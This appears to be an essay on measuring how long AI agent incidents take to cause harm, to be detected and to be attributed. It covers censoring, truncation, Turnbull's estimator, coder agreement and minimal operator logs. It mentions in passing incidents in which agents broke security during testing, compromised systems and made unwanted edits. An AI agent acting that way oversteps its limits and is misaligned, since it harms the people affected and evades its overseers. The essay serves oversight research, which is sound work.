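When a source doesn't give an event's exact date, a coder should enter the range its text supports rather than whatever date is available. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but its text places the break-ins between April and July. A coder with no other source should enter April to July, even though that range is wide.

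OpenAI's June incident has two possible detection delays because people can reasonably disagree about what the responders understood on 27 June. One delay ends on 27 June and the other on 5 July, and they belong in separate entries. A single range between those dates would imply that detection might have happened on 1 July, which nobody has suggested.

The AISI row would probably show harm if the definition had no exception for systems set up to receive attacks, because an agent briefly reached such a system.

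### Subtracting one range from another

The shortest possible delay runs from the latest possible start to the earliest possible end, and the longest runs from the earliest start to the latest end. Anthropic says only that its fourth incident happened in January 2026 and that it found the incident in August. The range is therefore:

shortest: 31 January to 1 August = 182 days

longest: 1 January to 31 August = 242 days

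If the two dates are unrelated and every day in each month is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the true figure lies between 197 and 227 days. The extremes are less likely because they require the two dates to fall at opposite ends of their months. But Anthropic did not choose the dates at random, so the full range is safer to publish.

The total of two consecutive delays should be calculated from the start of the first to the end of the second, not by adding their ranges. At Hugging Face, the first loss has an exact time and the match with OpenAI came on 20 July, so the total is between 8 days 19 hours and 9 days 19 hours. Adding the shortest estimates for the detection and attribution delays gives about 6 days 10 hours, and adding the longest gives about 12 days 5 hours. This range is too wide because if Hugging Face noticed later, its detection delay was longer and its attribution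 delay was shorter by the same amount.

In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) advise against the common shortcut of replacing each range with its midpoint, because it can bias the results. They note that even an event with a single recorded date could have happened at any time that day. *Comparison of incubation period distribution of human infections with MERS-CoV* allows for this by widening ranges by half a day at each end, so that exposure two or three days before symptoms becomes 1.5 to 3.5 days. It also warns that midpoints make the incubation period look too long.

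*On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* notes that midpoints work with existing software and give simple formulas for the standard error, while the main alternative needs custom programming. For a dozen incidents, though, reporting the ranges is easy enough.

Dating an event by the inspection that found it also makes the event seem later than it was. *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach*, a paper on measuring worm lifespans, found that this practice overestimated lifespan by about half the time between checks, or 1.5 days when researchers checked every three days. Suppose a company audits its agent's work every 30 days and dates each harm from the audit that found it. The action-to-harm delay will look about 15 days too long on average, and the detection delay will look like zero.

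### Why recent incidents look quick to surface

On 3 September 2026, the moderator of DseWiki had known about the unwanted edits for 93 days, but the public did not yet know whose agents had made them. Anyone following the case could have recorded a public attribution delay of "more than 93 days". This is called censoring, because the case is in the data but its delay has not ended. An analyst compiling public reports that day would have had no entry for DseWiki, which is called truncation.

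Both problems hide long delays. Charniga and colleagues note that discarding censored cases has the same effect as truncation, so a coder who drops every unsolved incident will underestimate the delay.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the total delay, from the action until the public can learn that an agent was responsible, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. In this distribution, an incident that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing each day, however old it is. The share known after *t* days is

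share known = 1 − e^(−*t*/60)

After 30 days that is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

| Days since the action | Share of incidents known | Average delay among those known |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 14 days |
| 90 | 78% | 34 days |
| 180 | 95% | 51 days |

The true average is 60 days in every row. An analyst who looked only at last month's incidents would see an average of two weeks or less and might conclude that people had become much better at catching agents.

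Growth in the number of incidents adds to the problem, because a larger share of them are recent. If incidents doubled every 180 days and the true average delay stayed at 60 days, the incidents that surfaced in any given week would have an average delay of 49 days.

According to Charniga and colleagues, one analysis of early COVID-19 cases estimated a mean incubation period of 3.49 days without correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after correcting for it. The uncorrected estimate implied that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, but the corrected estimate implied that covering 99% would take 14 days.

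Voluntary reports of drug side effects are closer to AI incident collections. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) simulated such reports in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*. In one set of simulations, 80% of reactions were quick enough to occur within the longest observation period. Ignoring truncation still more than doubled the estimated rate of onset, equivalent to cutting an average delay from 20 weeks to about eight. In 64 real French cases of lymphoma after treatment with a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, correcting for truncation changed the estimated average delay by at least 58 weeks.

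Truncation can also make slow detection seem to go with fast attribution, even if the two are unrelated. The three delays occur in sequence, and an incident usually enters a collection only when all three have ended. Among incidents that are 30 days old, one that took 25 days to detect can appear only if somebody traced it within the next five.

### Estimating a curve from ranges

A survival curve shows the share of incidents still undetected after each number of days. The usual method of drawing one requires, for each incident, either the exact detection time or a date up to which nobody had noticed. When each delay is known only as a range, statisticians often use Turnbull's estimator instead. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* applies it to male Ebola survivors, for whom doctors knew only that the virus had disappeared from the semen between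 two tests.

The method estimates *S*(*t*), the share of delays longer than *t*, by finding the curve that makes the observed ranges most likely. The probability that an incident's delay lies between *L* and *R* is *S*(*L*) − *S*(*R*), and the method maximises the product of these probabilities over all incidents.

In an invented example, four incidents have detection delays of 0 to 10 days, 0 to 10 days, 5 to 20 days and 15 to 30 days. The product is largest when all the delays fall between days 5 and 10 or between days 15 and 20, where ranges overlap. The first two incidents fit only the earlier period, the third fits both, and the fourth fits only the later period.

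1. Start by giving each period a 50% share.
2. Split the flexible incident equally between them. The earlier period now has 2.5 of the four incidents, or 62.5%.
3. Split the flexible incident again, this time 62.5 to 37.5. The earlier period rises to 65.6%.
4. Repeat until the shares stop changing, at two-thirds and one-third.

An estimated two-thirds of the delays lasted 10 days or less. The data do not determine the shape of the curve between days 5 and 10, so a smooth line there would suggest detail that the data do not support.

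*Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* states the important assumption of non-informative censoring. For agents, this means that the width of a range must not be related to the length of the delay. That is doubtful when companies write their own accounts, because a company may be vaguer about an embarrassing delay. Anthropic gave the exact day it found its first three incidents, but only the month for the fourth, which had the longest delay. There may be an innocent reason, but if companies generally report longer delays less precisely, the estimator will be biased.

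### Correcting for incidents nobody has found

Turnbull's basic method uses only the incidents in the data and does not account for missing ones. Statisticians faced the problem of missing cases early in the AIDS epidemic, when they wanted to know how long the disease took to develop after infection. For patients infected by a blood transfusion, the transfusion date gave the date of infection. But researchers could identify these patients only after they fell ill, so people with long incubation periods were missing. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses data on 295 such patients, all diagnosed between 1982 and 1986.

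The solution was to treat the process in reverse time, an approach that *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* credits to Lagakos and colleagues. A forward calculation would need the number of infected people who were still healthy, which nobody knew. The reverse calculation finds the share of people whose delay was exactly *j* months, among those whose delay was at most *j* and who would have been in the data even with a delay of *j*.

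The same arithmetic works for incidents. In this invented example, agents act in January, February and March, and an analyst counts the incidents discovered by the end of the third month of observation.

| Month of the action | Found in 1st month | Found in 2nd month | Found in 3rd month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| February | 5 | 3 | Too early to know |
| March | 5 | Too early to know | Too early to know |

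Of the 23 known incidents, 15 surfaced in their first month, which is 65%. The correction starts with the longest delay. Only January's incidents could have shown a three-month delay, and two of those ten did, so 80% surfaced within two months. January and February together have 16 incidents that surfaced within two months, and six of them took until the second month. The share that surfaced in the first month is therefore

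(1 − 2/10) × (1 − 6/16) = 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%

The true share is half, not 65%, if every incident surfaces within three months. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) stress this condition in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. The table would look the same if another ten incidents from each month were going to take a year to surface. The correction recovers the distribution of delays shorter than the observation period, but it cannot show how many delays are longer.

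Fitting a standard curve doesn't fully solve this, because the long end of the curve is a guess. Seaman and colleagues warn that the delays may fall into two groups, as they might if some seriously ill COVID-19 patients spent a long time on ventilators. Agent incidents could easily divide this way. Anthropic explained in August that, before July, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A break-in might surface within days if its transcript was sampled, but otherwise might go unnoticed until another company had a scandal.

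The correction also assumes that the delay does not depend on when the action took place. That is plainly false for developers' incidents. Anthropic's July review found incidents of different ages on the same day, so the older ones had longer delays. By contrast, the analysis of the AIDS data found no strong evidence against a similar assumption.

Where the assumptions hold, the correction can also estimate how many incidents are missing. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* uses it to estimate how many patients are missing from a disease register because diagnosis is slow. In the 60-day model, 39 incidents known 30 days after the action would suggest that about 100 had occurred. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing estimates with and without the correction for truncation, so readers can see how much it changes the results.

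### Medians, early catches and gradual harm

The three delays in one incident add up to its total delay. Their medians across several incidents may not add up to the median total, as with the Hugging Face intrusion, DseWiki (with OpenAI's probable private attribution) and Anthropic's January incident.

| | Action to harm | Detection | Attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0 days | 2 days | 7 days | 9 days |
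| DseWiki | 0 days | 9 days | 19 days | 28 days |
| Anthropic, January | 0 days | 182 to 242 days | 0 days | 182 to 242 days |
| Median | 0 days | 9 days | 7 days | 28 days |

The medians of the three delays add up to 16 days, but the median total delay is 28 days. The sum mixes delays from different incidents, because the median detection delay comes from DseWiki and the median attribution delay comes from Hugging Face. Averages do add up, but one very long delay can dominate them, and nobody can calculate them until every delay has ended. Reports should publish the delays for each incident and calculate the median total from the incidents' totals.

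Medians have one advantage here. The January range is 60 days wide, but the median is the same wherever the true value lies.

Incidents that somebody stopped before harm need to be recorded as a separate outcome, because leaving them out can make good monitoring look bad. For example, if 100 dangerous actions all lead to harm, and people detect 60 of the harms after one day and the other 40 after 30 days, the average detection delay is 12.6 days. If a new monitor then stops the 60 easily detected actions before they cause harm, the average delay rises to 30 days, even though the number of harms has fallen by 60%.

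Treating those 60 cases as censored would not help, because it would assume that harm would eventually occur in them. Coders should assign each case one of three outcomes: harm occurred, somebody stopped the action before harm, or no harm was known by a stated date. They should also report the share of cases with each outcome. A case should leave the third group only when evidence shows that one of the other two outcomes applies.

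When harm builds gradually, coders need a threshold for when it starts. Suppose an agent sets prices slightly too low and loses a shop $40 a day. If the threshold is $1,000 in total losses, the harm starts on day 25. If the owner notices on day 60, the detection delay is 35 days, and the shop has lost $2,400 by then. Coders should also record the date of the first loss, because an analyst who uses a different threshold will need it.

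The threshold should depend on how much harm somebody has suffered, not on how easy the harm is to see. If the shop's daily takings normally vary with a standard deviation of $200, and the days are independent, a shortfall of $40 a day takes about 100 days to stand out by two standard deviations:

40*n* = 2 × 200 × √*n*, so *n* = 100

An analyst who dated the harm from when it became statistically visible would put the onset on day 100, when the shop would already have lost $4,000. That would give even a very slow owner a short detection delay.

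### Checking the coding

Two people should independently code each incident from the same sources, then report how well they agree on each moment separately: when the harm occurred, when someone noticed it and when someone traced it to the agent. If they reported only a single score, readers could miss that the coders agreed almost perfectly on when a database disappeared but hardly at all on when anyone understood why.

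For times, the coders can report how often their ranges overlap and how far apart the end points are. They should also report the width of the ranges alongside the agreement, because a range as wide as "sometime in 2026" overlaps with any other range in that year.

For categories such as the outcome or the level of attribution, raw agreement can mislead when one answer is common. Suppose two coders judge whether harm occurred in 20 incidents. Each says yes 18 times, and they agree on 18 incidents, or 90%. Two people who said yes 90% of the time at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

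κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Perfect agreement would score 1, so 0.44 is much less impressive than 90%.

Independent coders can still share a bad rule. The remedy is to repeat the analysis with different choices and see which results change.

| Choice | Action-to-harm delay | Detection delay | Attribution delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that starts the clock | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
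| Definition of harm | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes only if the action changes |
| Observer for detection | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Level of attribution | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |

Choosing a different starting action should therefore not change a finding about detection. If it does, the coder has probably also changed the recorded time of the harm.

### The shortest record an operator could keep

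Operators need surprisingly little information to make all three delays measurable.

| Delay | Shortest useful record |
|---|---|
| Action to harm | Time, run identifier and target of each agent action that changes something; time of the first loss or wrong change in the affected system |
| Detection | Time of each alert or complaint; who first recognised the problem, when, and a sentence on what they understood |
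| Attribution | Time when somebody tied the problem to an agent, the level they reached, and the run or step identifier |

All times should use one time zone. The sentence about what people understood is the item most likely to be missing, and it could have settled whether OpenAI detected its June compromise on 27 June or 5 July.

The list leaves out the agent's reasoning and the user's messages, which are the most sensitive parts of a transcript. Ezell and colleagues recognise that thorough investigation can conflict with privacy. A short log of times and identifiers avoids much of that conflict, but investigators would still need the full transcript to find out why the agent acted as it did.

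Operators should keep the log for longer than the longest detection delay they want to measure. For Anthropic's January incident, even 180 days would have been too short. Storage is not a serious obstacle, because a million recorded actions a day, at 200 bytes per entry, would take up 73 gigabytes a year.

### What a dozen uneven cases can support

A dozen incidents, ranging from a deleted database to edits on a forgotten wiki, are currently too few and too varied for the survival curves and corrections. Even with 100 reports, Leroy and colleagues' corrected method failed to produce an estimate in 224 of 1,000 simulations when only a quarter of reactions fell within the longest period of observation.

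How the cases came to light is a bigger problem than how few there are. If somebody drew five incidents at random from all those that agents cause, there would be a 94% chance that the median delay across all incidents lay between the shortest and longest delays of the five. (The range misses the median only if all five delays fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.) Even this crude estimate isn't valid for incidents that became known because they were dramatic, or because one testing company's customers all checked their records in the same summer.

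Individual ranges can still answer some questions without any sampling. Anthropic's January incident took at least 182 days to find, so developers don't always notice break-ins within three months. It also took longer to find than Anthropic's April incident, which took 85 to 114 days. Google's range of one to three months overlaps with the April range, so either of those two could have taken longer.

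Comparisons within a case can reveal more, because much stays the same. PyPI caught the malicious package in under an hour, while Anthropic learned of it only through its July review. The difference can't be due to one package being harder to spot than another. OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June but began stopping it within hours of the alert of 19 July. The agents' behaviour had changed in the meantime, so this is weaker evidence about the responders, but it does show that the same company can react at different speeds.

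None of this gives a typical delay. To estimate one, operators would have to select runs before knowing how they turned out, for example by reading 1,000 random transcripts each month and following up every harm they found. Even that sample may be too small if harm is rare, because finding no harm in a month would still be compatible with harm in about 0.3% of runs, or 3,000 per million.
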